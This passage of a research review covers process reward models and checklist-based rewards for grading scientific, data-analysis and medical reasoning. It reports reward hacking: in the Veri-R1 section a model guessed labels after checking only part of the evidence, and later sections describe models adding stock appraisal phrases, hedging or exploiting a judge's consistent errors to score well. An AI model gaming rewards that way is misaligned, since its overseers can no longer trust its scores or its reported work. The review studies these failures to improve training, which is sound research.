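| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Each field had at most 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.7 points. The gains in biology and philosophy amount to less than one question.

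Mathematics PRMs did worse still on data analysis, where an agent writes and runs code to answer questions about a set of files. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had several PRMs pick the best of 16 attempts at each task in the DABStep benchmark. A majority vote solved 38.0% of the tasks, compared with 29.1% for a mathematics PRM with 72 billion parameters and 24.0% for a smaller one from the same family. The smaller PRM had solved 29.6% when choosing from only four attempts. Picking at random would do equally well with four attempts or 16, so this PRM was giving its highest scores to wrong solutions.

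MedPRMBench tests error detection directly. Its evaluation set pairs 6,500 sound solutions to medical questions with altered versions containing errors of 14 types, such as a missing safety check or an overconfident claim. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians took part in the review. Zheng and colleagues tested six PRMs trained outside medicine, but reported medical results only for the three that had first come close to matching their published scores on mathematics. The best found 31.7% of the erroneous steps and accepted 94.5% of the correct ones. The other two each found about 5% of the erroneous steps.

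### Training on other fields

VersaPRM is a mathematics PRM that Zeng and colleagues trained further on their machine-labelled solutions. In a separate comparison on law questions, it gained 7.9% over majority voting, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.3%. The training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and the same model wrote both sets of solutions, so some of VersaPRM's gain may come from familiarity with the format.

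*ContextPRM* (2025) is based on the idea that a grader can check whether one step follows from the previous one without knowing much about the subject. Its developers had GPT-4o-mini relabel the VersaPRM solutions under a stricter standard, which failed any step that was false, misread the question, did not follow, or was irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini found a bad step in 24.7% of the solutions that the original judge had passed. The developers also trained the PRM to score each step from only the question, the previous step and the step itself.

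In nine fields outside mathematics and the mathematical sciences, including law, history and philosophy, ContextPRM improved on majority voting by an average of 6.5%, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM. Its new labels and new input format each improved on VersaPRM by about 1% when used alone. Together they added 4.3%, but accuracy in mathematics fell by 2.2%.

It isn't clear that ContextPRM succeeds by judging coherence. In one of its developers' examples, a solution includes the false claim that the body needs biotin for a process that breaks down fatty acids, when the vitamin required is riboflavin. VersaPRM gave this step a score of 0.98, while ContextPRM correctly gave it 0.01. But the step follows smoothly from the one before, so ContextPRM's gain may come partly from better detection of factual errors.

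The narrow input is also a problem when grading evidence. Suppose the first step is that doctors gave drug X to the sickest patients, the second gives death rates of 25% with the drug and 16% without it, and the third is the conclusion that the drug raises mortality. When ContextPRM scores the conclusion, its input includes the death rates but, unless the question mentions it, not the fact that the sickest patients got the drug. That fact could explain the higher death rate.

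Training on medical errors worked well for grading medical reasoning. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on 6,870 more questions with paired solutions. After training, it found 75.7% of the erroneous steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, found 79.0% of the erroneous steps but accepted only 74.3% of the correct ones.

The trained model found 97.5% of altered numbers and 86.3% of overconfident claims, but only 53.4% of the errors made by deleting a prerequisite step. AI reviewers also had difficulty with deletions in psychology papers. These rates may not carry over to natural errors, because the inserted errors left traces in the wording. In a matched sample, a simple classifier that saw only the words of a single step had an AUROC of 0.75.

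The medical PRM also did fairly well on mathematics, although it was trained without mathematical step labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, its F1 score rose from 10.8 before medical training to 55.3 after it, fourth among ten PRMs. One explanation is that Qwen3-8B was already good enough at mathematics and only had to learn to flag bad steps. A Llama model with the same training did equally well in medicine but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench, so success in mathematics depends heavily on the base model.

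### Do step scores beat outcome scores?

Lee and colleagues dispute the common assumption that step scores are better than outcome scores. They compared four grader designs, using the same base models and questions. Two gave a score directly and two wrote a critique first. Within each pair, one learned from step labels and the other from whether the final answer was correct. The graders trained on final answers also read the whole solution, and their accuracy dropped when the researchers replaced its intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

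In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, the direct step grader beat the direct outcome grader. Across the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, the two were about equal. Of all four designs, the outcome grader that wrote critiques was the best and the step grader that wrote critiques was the worst.

Their explanation starts with length, because a step grader has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will pass 90% of sound five-step solutions but only 55% of sound thirty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a step grader's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome grader's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length.

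The evidence across fields only partly supports this. The step grader that wrote critiques had smaller gains over majority voting in fields with longer solutions (correlation −0.61). For the direct step grader, the correlation was only −0.06.

The other part of their explanation is label noise. The step labels for MMLU-Pro came from the VersaPRM judge, which was wrong about roughly a quarter of solutions. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the direct step grader got much worse. The grader that wrote critiques withstood the noise, but it trained on few critiques of long solutions, because the researchers kept a critique only if all its step verdicts matched the labels. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, 77% of critiques of five-step solutions pass this filter, compared with 36% for twenty steps. The grader therefore trained mostly on solutions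 shorter than those in the test. But relaxing the filter or cleaning the labels did not improve its results, so this explanation remains uncertain.

The comparison shows that noisy step labels may be no more useful than a reliable answer key. Accurate step labels could still add something, and a researcher studying an open question has no answer key to use instead.

The scoring also favours outcome graders, because a solution counts as good whenever its final answer is right. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of cases had a wrong step and a right answer. Lee and colleagues treat a step grader's rejection of such a solution as a failure. That is fair if a later step corrects the mistake, but the 15.3% also includes any solutions that reached the right answer by luck, and a grader of evidence should reject those.

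Step scores have also been useful as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a science model trained with step rewards to one trained with outcome rewards. Step rewards raised its score from 40.2 to 54.6 on a test about molecules, but only from 68.7 to 69.6 on a test about laboratory protocols. The PRM that supplied the rewards had trained on data from the same collection as the molecule test, which may explain the larger gain.

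### Errors that leave the calculation intact

Qiu and colleagues found two common mistakes behind mathematics PRMs' failures on data analysis. One was failing to catch "silent errors", where code runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre buffer zone on a deforestation map and saved the image. The saved image didn't contain the buffer zone, but the PRM marked the step correct.

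The other mistake the researchers found was that PRMs often gave low scores to useful exploration, even when the agent went on to reach the right answer. For example, an agent guessed the name of a column in a data file and got an error message, which is a quick way to learn how the file is organised.

The paper's own model, DataPRM, can run code to check intermediate results. It scores a step 1 if the step is correct, 0.5 if it contains a mistake the agent can recover from, and 0 if it contains a fatal error. When DataPRM chose among 16 attempts, 40.9% of the DABStep tasks were solved, 2.9 points more than with majority voting. A version with neither code access nor the 0.5 grade reached 38.9%. On 78 tasks from another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, 20 were solved with DataPRM and 18 with majority voting.

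A grader like this could open the patient records behind Study A, split the deaths by severity, and find that the treated patients did better in both groups, which a grader that saw only the two death rates could not do. DataPRM would still have to identify severity as the variable to check. Its score of 0.5 also means a recoverable mistake, not moderate support. Rerunning code can also be impractical. DataPRM normally reruns an agent's earlier code before it checks a step, but the agents in *AdaPRA* (2026) train models for hours, so *AdaPRA* had to connect DataPRM to their live files instead.

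Zhao and colleagues designed Sci-PRM to judge scientific code and literature searches without running them. Its labels come mainly from completions, after an automatic check for code that crashes and searches that return nothing. The table gives F1 scores for judging steps.

| Grader | Steps that use tools | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.53 | 0.83 |
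| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Sci-PRM | 0.56 | 0.83 |

General models score much lower on tool steps than on other steps, but most of the difference probably comes from how rarely tool steps have a positive label, since random guessing shows nearly as large a gap. Zhao and colleagues instead conclude that general models are much worse at grading tool steps. Sci-PRM is also no better than Gemini on those steps.

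Running the code improved grading more than training did. On one set of molecular tasks, the small model from which Sci-PRM was built judged 51% of tool steps correctly from the text. Sci-PRM judged 76% correctly, and the small model reached 86% when it could execute the steps. Execution took almost five minutes per query, while Sci-PRM took less than a second. In a test on papers returned by a search tool, Sci-PRM caught 88% of the invented papers but also rejected 46% of the real ones.

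*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a program and a PRM. The program checks each step's format, arithmetic and units. The PRM then judges only whether the step applies the right formula to the right quantities. To train the PRM, the researchers altered correct steps in ways the program could not detect, for example by replacing an initial velocity with a final one and recalculating the result. On ProcessBench, the PRM had an average F1 of 68.8 alone and 74.2 with the program. The best earlier PRM in the comparison scored 73.5.

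The method could be adapted to the drug X step, which also uses correct arithmetic on the wrong quantities. A developer could take a step that compares the severity-adjusted death rates (17.5% and 25%) and substitute the raw rates (25% and 16%). A PRM trained on many such pairs might learn to detect when a comparison needs adjustment. But Zi and colleagues limit their method to problems that can be written as a series of calculations, and they label every step right or wrong, whereas even the adjusted rates give only moderate support to "drug X lowers mortality."

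### Missing knowledge or a different standard?

A mathematics PRM can fail on an empirical step for several reasons, each with its own remedy.

| What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | The PRM accepts that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids | Train it on the field or let it look up facts |
| Access to the data | The PRM can't see that a saved map has no buffer zone | Let it open files and run code |
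| A suitable standard | The PRM has to call "drug X probably lowers mortality" right or wrong | Train it on degrees of support |

Much of the evidence is consistent with graders lacking subject knowledge. Zeng and colleagues changed the subjects while keeping a standard close to PRM800K's, and this was enough to produce a sizeable gain in law. Adding DataPRM's middle grade, a small change of standard, raised the share of DABStep tasks solved from 39.8% to only 40.9%.

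However, most of these tests adopt the standard used in mathematics, so they are poorly suited to detecting a problem with that standard. VersaPRM's training data, for example, leaves out everything after the first bad step, as most of PRM800K does. If a review article cites one badly designed study and then three sound trials, a grader that stops at the first study will miss the evidence that justifies the conclusion. Taking the lowest step score has a similar effect, because one weak study can lower the score of the whole argument.

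Choosing answers to exam questions is also an insensitive test of whether a grader can find bad steps. The medical PRM found three quarters of the errors in MedPRMBench, yet using its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions raised accuracy on two medical exams by only 0.24 to 1.10 points. When it picked a single solution, it did worse than majority voting in five of six comparisons. Mathematics PRMs may therefore be able to recognise bad steps in history and philosophy even though they produce small gains in those subjects. Large gains are equally ambiguous, since a grader may produce them by recognising the right answer.

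The same pairs that would test causal judgment would also help rule out missing medical knowledge as the cause of a PRM's errors. A lottery assigns drug X in one version, and doctors choose who gets it in the other. The second version should state that the doctors chose the sickest patients, who die more often anyway. If a PRM gives the step "more treated patients died, so drug X raises mortality" the same score in both versions, a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. MedPRMBench also uses pairs, but they change the steps and keep the patient's case the same.

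## How can the appraisal of evidence be made a training signal?

Developers can reward a model for how it handles evidence as well as for its final answer. In *FaithMed*, published in July 2026, a checklist drawn from evidence-based medicine made small models more accurate than final-answer rewards alone did. But the rewards tried so far mostly check visible behaviour, such as citing the right passage or admitting that the evidence is thin. A model can learn this behaviour without getting better at weighing evidence. In one project, a model began taking such a shortcut after about 60 training steps.

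### A checklist for evidence-based medicine

The models in *FaithMed* answer medical exam questions. At each step the model either searches a medical library or gives its final answer. The checklist follows the five parts of evidence-based medicine: ask, acquire, appraise, apply and assess.

The researchers designed 26 yes-or-no criteria with clinicians and had a language-model judge apply them to 300 sample solutions. They then merged criteria that nearly always agreed, had a model rewrite those that seldom applied, and removed those that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of solutions met. This left 15 criteria, three for each part, and a medical expert made the final edits. The procedure keeps criteria that distinguish between solutions, but it would drop an important check that the sample solutions almost never made.

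| Part | Steps it applies to | One of its three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | The model narrows the problem to a specific question |
| Acquire | Any search | The query keeps details that could change the answer, such as the patient's age group |
| Appraise | Any step after a search has returned passages | Each cited claim matches its passage in direction and strength, with no unstated inference |
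| Apply | Any step after a search has returned passages | The model compares the patients in a passage with the patient in the question |
| Assess | The final answer | The model admits it when the evidence is weak |

The appraise criterion in the table would catch one version of the drug X error. A model fails if it cites a passage from Study A for "drug X raises mortality" when the passage gives only the two death rates, because the model has added an inference. It passes if it repeats the claim from a passage that states the drug raised mortality. None of the 15 criteria covers how patients came to receive a treatment or how many dropped out of a trial. The closest one, under "apply", favours more direct or authoritative sources. "Appraise" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it does for a reviewer using RoB 2.

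### From marks to a reward

For each question, the model in training makes eight attempts. Every step gets a credit, which is positive if training should make the step more likely and negative if it should make it less likely:

> credit = outcome term + 0.05 × process term
>
> outcome term = (attempt's reward − mean reward of the eight attempts) / standard deviation
>
> process term = (step's score − mean score of similar steps) / standard deviation

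An attempt's reward is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. To score a step, the judge marks each applicable criterion 1 if the step meets it and 0 if not. The program subtracts from each mark the share of similar steps that met the same criterion, then adds up the results. (The paper's formula uses this sum, but its appendix also describes an average.) All first steps on a question count as similar, and so do later steps if the model had just read nearly the same passages.

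Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, so the outcome term is 1 for those and −1 for the others. Suppose also that four attempts found Study A, and that their next steps met 2, 2, 3 and 5 of the six criteria for appraising and applying evidence. The best of these steps scores 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Its credit is 1.08 if the attempt went on to the right answer and −0.92 if it didn't. Training still makes a careful appraisal less likely if the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

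The process term matters most when all eight attempts are right or all are wrong. Every attempt then has the same outcome score, so the outcome term is zero and only the checklist separates good steps from bad ones. Such ties may partly explain why a weight of 0.05 had a visible effect.

### More accurate answers, but little self-checking

*FaithMed* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on seven medical benchmarks. Some models first learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, through supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy.

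| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, after fine-tuning | 4B, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Outcome only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Outcome and process, whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Outcome and process, each step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Scoring each attempt as a whole with the same checklist added almost nothing to the outcome reward and lowered accuracy after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to good searches being penalized for poor appraisals later in the same attempt.

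Step rewards raised the 4B model's accuracy by 4.7 points over outcome rewards, but more than half of that gain came from a medical calculation benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 2.5 points. The overall gain shrank to 2.1 points when the model was first fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, partly because fine-tuning had already brought its accuracy on calculations to 57.8%. The 1.7B model's gain was spread more evenly across benchmarks and fell from 6.8 points to 1.1 after fine-tuning.

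The judge's average marks for the 4B model also rose, from 26.1% to 48.5% for "appraise" and from 9.0% to 19.1% for "assess". DeepSeek-R1 scored only 14.6% for "assess", so even this much larger model rarely checked its own conclusion in the way the criteria require.

To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers retrained the 1.7B model with one part removed at a time. Without the appraise criteria, the model's appraise score was 9.4 points lower, at about 35.5%, but still 12 points above the untrained model's. So more than half of the improvement in appraisal came from rewarding other things, perhaps because a better search returns passages that are easier to cite correctly.

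### Adding up the evidence for a diagnosis

*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, March 2026) takes a more Bayesian approach. Its system, GLEAN, checks the work of an agent that requests examinations, laboratory tests and scans to diagnose hospital patients. GLEAN estimates the probability that the agent's final diagnosis is right.

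In principle, each step changes the odds of a right diagnosis by a Bayes factor:

> odds after step t = odds before it × P(step t given a right diagnosis and the earlier steps) / P(step t given a wrong diagnosis and the earlier steps)

As in Turing's codebreaking, the logarithms of these factors (e₁ for the first step, e₂ for the second, and so on) can be added:

> final log-odds = starting log-odds + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

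This sum is exact even if the steps depend on each other, because each factor accounts for the earlier steps. But nobody can calculate the factors, because that would require the probability of every possible examination report and every possible decision by the agent.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use a substitute. A language-model judge reads the case so far, the current step and a clinical guideline for the final diagnosis, and answers whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The step's rating, s, is the judge's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no". GLEAN converts the ratings to log-odds and adds them, halving the weight for each step back from the end:

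> S = Σ 0.5^(T − t) × log [s_t / (1 − s_t)]
>
> log-odds that the diagnosis is right = w × S + b

w and b come from 100 earlier cases with known diagnoses. GLEAN averages over all their plausible values instead of picking the best pair.

Suppose an agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, in three steps. The ratings here are imaginary, and the log-odds are in decibans.

| Step | Rating | Log-odds | Weight | Contribution |
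|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's history fits | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
| The examination finds no fever or tenderness | 0.4 | −1.8 | 1/2 | −0.9 |
| A scan shows an inflamed bowel | 0.9 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 |

The total is about 10 decibans, which would mean a probability of 0.91 if the ratings were true weights of evidence. If the 100 earlier cases gave a w of 0.8 and a b of −4, the log-odds would be 4 decibans and the probability 0.72.

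The correction is necessary because a judge's rating isn't a Bayes factor. A judge might rate ordering routine blood tests 0.9 under almost any guideline, although agents order them just as often on the way to a wrong diagnosis. The fitted numbers correct for this on average, but they don't identify which high ratings were uninformative. Unlike the exact sum, the substitute also depends on the order of the steps. Reversing the same three ratings would give a probability of 0.61. Zhang and colleagues discount early steps because the agent knows little then and its decisions are noisy.

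For uncertain cases, GLEAN consults another guideline and also rates the steps against guidelines for rival diagnoses. It then subtracts a fifth of the best rival's log-odds from each step's log-odds. A step that fits the diagnosis and a rival equally well, at 0.9 each, falls only to 0.85, even though a Bayes factor comparing the two would be 1, favoring neither. Subtracting half instead of a fifth improved the ranking of diagnoses slightly but made the probabilities less accurate.

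### GLEAN's results on three diseases

The test cases were real hospital records of patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis. The table shows results with Qwen3-30B as both agent and judge. GLEAN used three guidelines per case plus the extra checks. "Repeated attempts" means the share of 16 attempts that reached the same diagnosis. Each cell lists AUROC, then the Brier score (lower is better).

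| Disease | GLEAN | Repeated attempts | Med-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.91 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.47 |
| Cholecystitis | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.75 / 0.36 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.91 / 0.12 | 0.82 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.55 |

GLEAN has an advantage on Brier score because, unlike the other two methods, it was calibrated on known cases, but calibration has little effect on AUROC. A separate comparison with a smaller agent added the parts of the method one at a time. Asking the judge about the whole case gave an AUROC of 0.69. Adding a guideline raised it to 0.79, and rating the steps separately and summing the ratings raised it to 0.85. Calibration then left AUROC about the same but lowered the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16.

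GLEAN can also select among diagnoses. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised the larger agent's accuracy from 58.9% to 78.3%, compared with 70.0% for picking the most common diagnosis.

These probabilities are still not grades of individual steps. Each calibration case is labeled only by whether the final diagnosis was right, so a lucky diagnosis counts as a success. GLEAN also chooses its guidelines based on the final diagnosis, so the same blood test on the same patient can get different ratings depending on what the agent concluded later. Three clinicians marked the first error in 50 cases and agreed well (kappa 0.78), but the paper doesn't report whether GLEAN's confidence fell at the steps they marked.

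Zhang and colleagues used GLEAN to check diagnoses, not to train the agent. An agent rewarded for each step's contribution to the total could learn to skip examinations that might contradict its diagnosis. In the example, the examination lowered the total because it turned up contrary evidence.

Med-PRM (2025), the weakest method in the table, is a process reward model that Yun and colleagues built for medical reasoning. It uses guidelines as the standard for rewarding each step. After each step, it predicts a plus or minus sign, and the probability of a plus is the step's score. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the mismatch between the exam questions it was trained on and the task of judging an agent working through hospital records.

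### Rewards for finding the right evidence

If a dataset records which passages settle a claim, a program can check a model's evidence without a judge. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to check claims using up to three searches. The model answers "support", "refute" or "not enough info" and lists the passages it relied on. Its reward is

> 2 × (1 if the label is right, otherwise 0) × evidence weight + overlap + 1 if the format is right

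The overlap is the number of correct passages the model listed, divided by the number of passages on either its list or the official one. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, the evidence weight is 1 if the model listed every official passage, 0.5 if it listed more than half, and 0 otherwise. Claims whose true label is "not enough info" always have a weight of 1.

Suppose three passages together support a claim. A model that answers "support" and lists two of them plus an irrelevant one has an overlap of 2/4 and a weight of 0.5, so its reward is 2.5 out of a possible 4. If it lists only one of the three passages, it earns nothing for the right label and its reward is 1.33.

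The evidence weight was necessary. Without it, the share of the Qwen model's answers that listed all the official passages fell sharply after 60 training steps, even though the overlap still earned a reward. The model had apparently learned that it could often guess the label after checking only part of a claim. This is direct evidence of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With the full reward, the Qwen model got both the label and the evidence right on 38.8% of SciFact claims, up from 22.8%.

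*From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, June 2026) rewards a model at three stages of fact-checking. The model breaks a claim into questions, searches for answers, and then gives a verdict. The first two stages earn a reward for wording that overlaps with questions and answers written by human fact-checkers, and the third earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict.

With these stage rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0 on the AVeriTeC benchmark, compared with 31.0 when trained on verdicts alone. That gap overstates the improvement in judgment, because the benchmark counts a verdict only if the model's evidence matches the fact-checkers' closely enough, and the stage rewards encourage much the same thing. The accuracy of the verdicts themselves rose from 62.8% to 70.2%. Overlap in wording is also a poor test of evidence, since "drug X raised mortality" and "drug X lowered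 mortality" differ by one word.

The two projects' results differ on how best to assign credit. Yang and colleagues added up the stage rewards and gave every step in an attempt the same total, which barely helped in *FaithMed*. When they instead compared steps taken in similar situations, the score fell from 48.0 to 43.2. They suggest this is because fact-checking attempts seldom pass through the same situation twice. Another possible reason is that all their attempts go through the same three stages, so the totals are easier to compare than those of attempts with different numbers of searches.

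### Correct verdicts reached through defective steps

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an outcome reward would go to bad work. In each of its 750 cases, an agent investigates a real patient's hospital record. The agent answers "yes" or "no", or states that the question can't be settled because data are missing or the findings are medically ambiguous. Clinicians listed the checks that each type of case requires and the shortcuts it forbids, such as treating a billing code as proof of a diagnosis or asserting a cause that the record does not support. In one task, the agent must determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours after a scan, and must describe any injury as following the scan, not as caused by it.

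All 16 systems lost accuracy when Chatrath and colleagues stopped counting correct verdicts reached through a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.5 lost the least, falling from 76.1% to 71.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, falling from 72.7% to 57.9%. About one in five of Gemini's correct verdicts therefore involved a forbidden shortcut, and a reward based only on the outcome would have given them full credit.

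In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. The right answer was that data were missing. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer, and seven of them ruled out infection without a test. The three that answered correctly met none of the nine criteria for the investigation. GPT-5.6-Sol pointed out the missing test but still answered "no". Rewarding only the final answer would have reinforced the three undocumented investigations and discouraged the one that found the missing test.

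### Hedging

Hedging is an easy way to look careful. One of the assess criteria in *FaithMed* requires an explicit hedge when the evidence is weak, and an answer fails it if it expresses no uncertainty. Read literally, the criterion never penalises a hedge about strong evidence. The comparison with similar steps partly limits this problem, because a hedge brings no extra reward once every attempt contains one, but it does not train the model to stop hedging.

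The 4B model doesn't seem to have learned to hedge everywhere. It averaged 19.1% on the three assess criteria, so if the criteria count equally, at most 57% of its answers met the uncertainty criterion.

The reward in *Veri-R1* creates a stronger incentive. A correct "not enough info" label always earns 2 points, but a correct "support" label earns nothing if the model has found none of the official passages, and only 1 point if it has found more than half but not all. In the latter case, the model does better to answer "not enough info" than "support" unless it thinks "support" is at least twice as probable.

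On SciFact, the share of "not enough info" claims that the Qwen model got right rose from 63.7% to 90.3%, while the share of supported claims with the right label and evidence rose from 2.1% to 11.4%. The two figures aren't comparable, because "not enough info" claims didn't require a full set of evidence, so the gap may not mean the model is hedging. On FEVER, which has simpler claims, scores rose by about 5 points for "not enough info" claims and 41 points for supported claims. He and colleagues interpret the high "not enough info" scores as appropriate caution but don't test whether the model gives up too early.

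The systems in CliniCARE-Bench answered too readily. They gave definite answers in 21% to 55% of the cases that the evidence couldn't settle, but declined to answer in only 7% to 17% of the cases that it could. Some extra caution would therefore help current systems, and a reward should penalise both errors. A developer could also have the model state a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, as in the training of Ibis0, although that requires known outcomes.

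### Trivial claims and padding

A reward for support alone favours claims that are too weak to be wrong. The outcome term in *FaithMed* limits this, since a model that states only obvious facts still has to choose an answer. In fact-checking, the model can't choose a weak claim because somebody else supplies it. A model writing a research report has neither constraint, so its developer would need a separate score for the value of each claim.

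A reward that adds up step scores also risks encouraging trivial steps. If GLEAN gave all steps equal weight, ten safe but pointless steps rated 0.7 would add 37 decibans. Because it discounts earlier steps, they add less than 7.4, however many there are. But the discount also lets a model hide a mistake by adding steps after it. A step rated 0.1 lowers the score by 9.5 decibans if it comes last, but by only 1.2 if three more steps follow. Taking the lowest-rated step into account would make this harder. Nobody has yet reported training a model on GLEAN's score, so these effects are calculated, not observed.

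### Appraisal language without appraisal

Several criteria in *FaithMed* are based on patterns in the text. For example, to show that it has avoided a premature conclusion, the model must name a tempting first answer, give the clue that counts against it and switch to a better one. A model that knew the answer from the start could invent a mistake and correct it. It could also add "These patients may differ from ours" to a comment on any study.

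The paper acknowledges that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The rise in accuracy suggests that the models learned more than wording that satisfies the criteria, although better searches could account for much of the rise. In the paper's examples, the trained 4B model picks the passages relevant to a diagnosis, while the untrained model misreads a citation. These are selected cases, so they can't show how common either behaviour is.

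Chatrath and colleagues partly address this problem with a judge that reads a log of everything the agent did and credits a method described in the report only if the log confirms it. An agent can't earn credit for checking earlier blood tests that it never opened. But the log can't show whether a model that opened Study A thought about how doctors chose the patients. The paired versions of the drug X study would help here too, since a model that warns about confounding even when a lottery assigned the drug is only repeating a stock phrase.

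### Learning the judge's mistakes

Training also selects for the judge's errors, because it compares many attempts and reinforces the ones that score best. Suppose that all eight attempts at a question misread a study, and that the judge wrongly passes one misreading in ten. The chance that it passes at least one is 57%. If it passes exactly one, that step scores about two and a half standard deviations above the average for the eight on this criterion, so the misreading gets a large process term. Random errors partly cancel over many questions, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent one, such as passing any sentence with a citation.

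*FaithMed* used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge that rewarded the models in training, and its evaluation compares this judge with a newer one, Gemini 3 Flash. The older judge's marks match those reported for the trained 4B model, so the reported improvement apparently relies on the same judge used in training. The newer judge gave nearly the same average (51% against 50%) but a lower mark for "appraise" (44% against 48%). This is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of one judge. But the two judges come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and their agreement on individual marks was only 0.52 (kappa). The paper doesn't report how often either judge agreed with clinicians, which matters because noisy step labels can cancel the advantage of grading steps.

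Having a model grade itself is riskier still. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), models answered questions that required combining facts from several passages. Checking their own steps lowered their average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%. A separate verifier, trained on both sound steps and deliberately corrupted ones, checked each step before the model wrote the next and raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points.

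Disagreement between judges can also help find bad criteria before training starts. When five judges graded the investigations in CliniCARE-Bench, they disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria. The most disputed criteria were those an independent expert had flagged as too vague, and Chatrath and colleagues send such criteria back to experts for rewriting. Comparing the judges wouldn't reveal an error that all five share. To find that kind of error, a clinician has to read a sample of the steps that the judges passed, and keep doing so during training, because the model's steps change as it learns what the judges accept.
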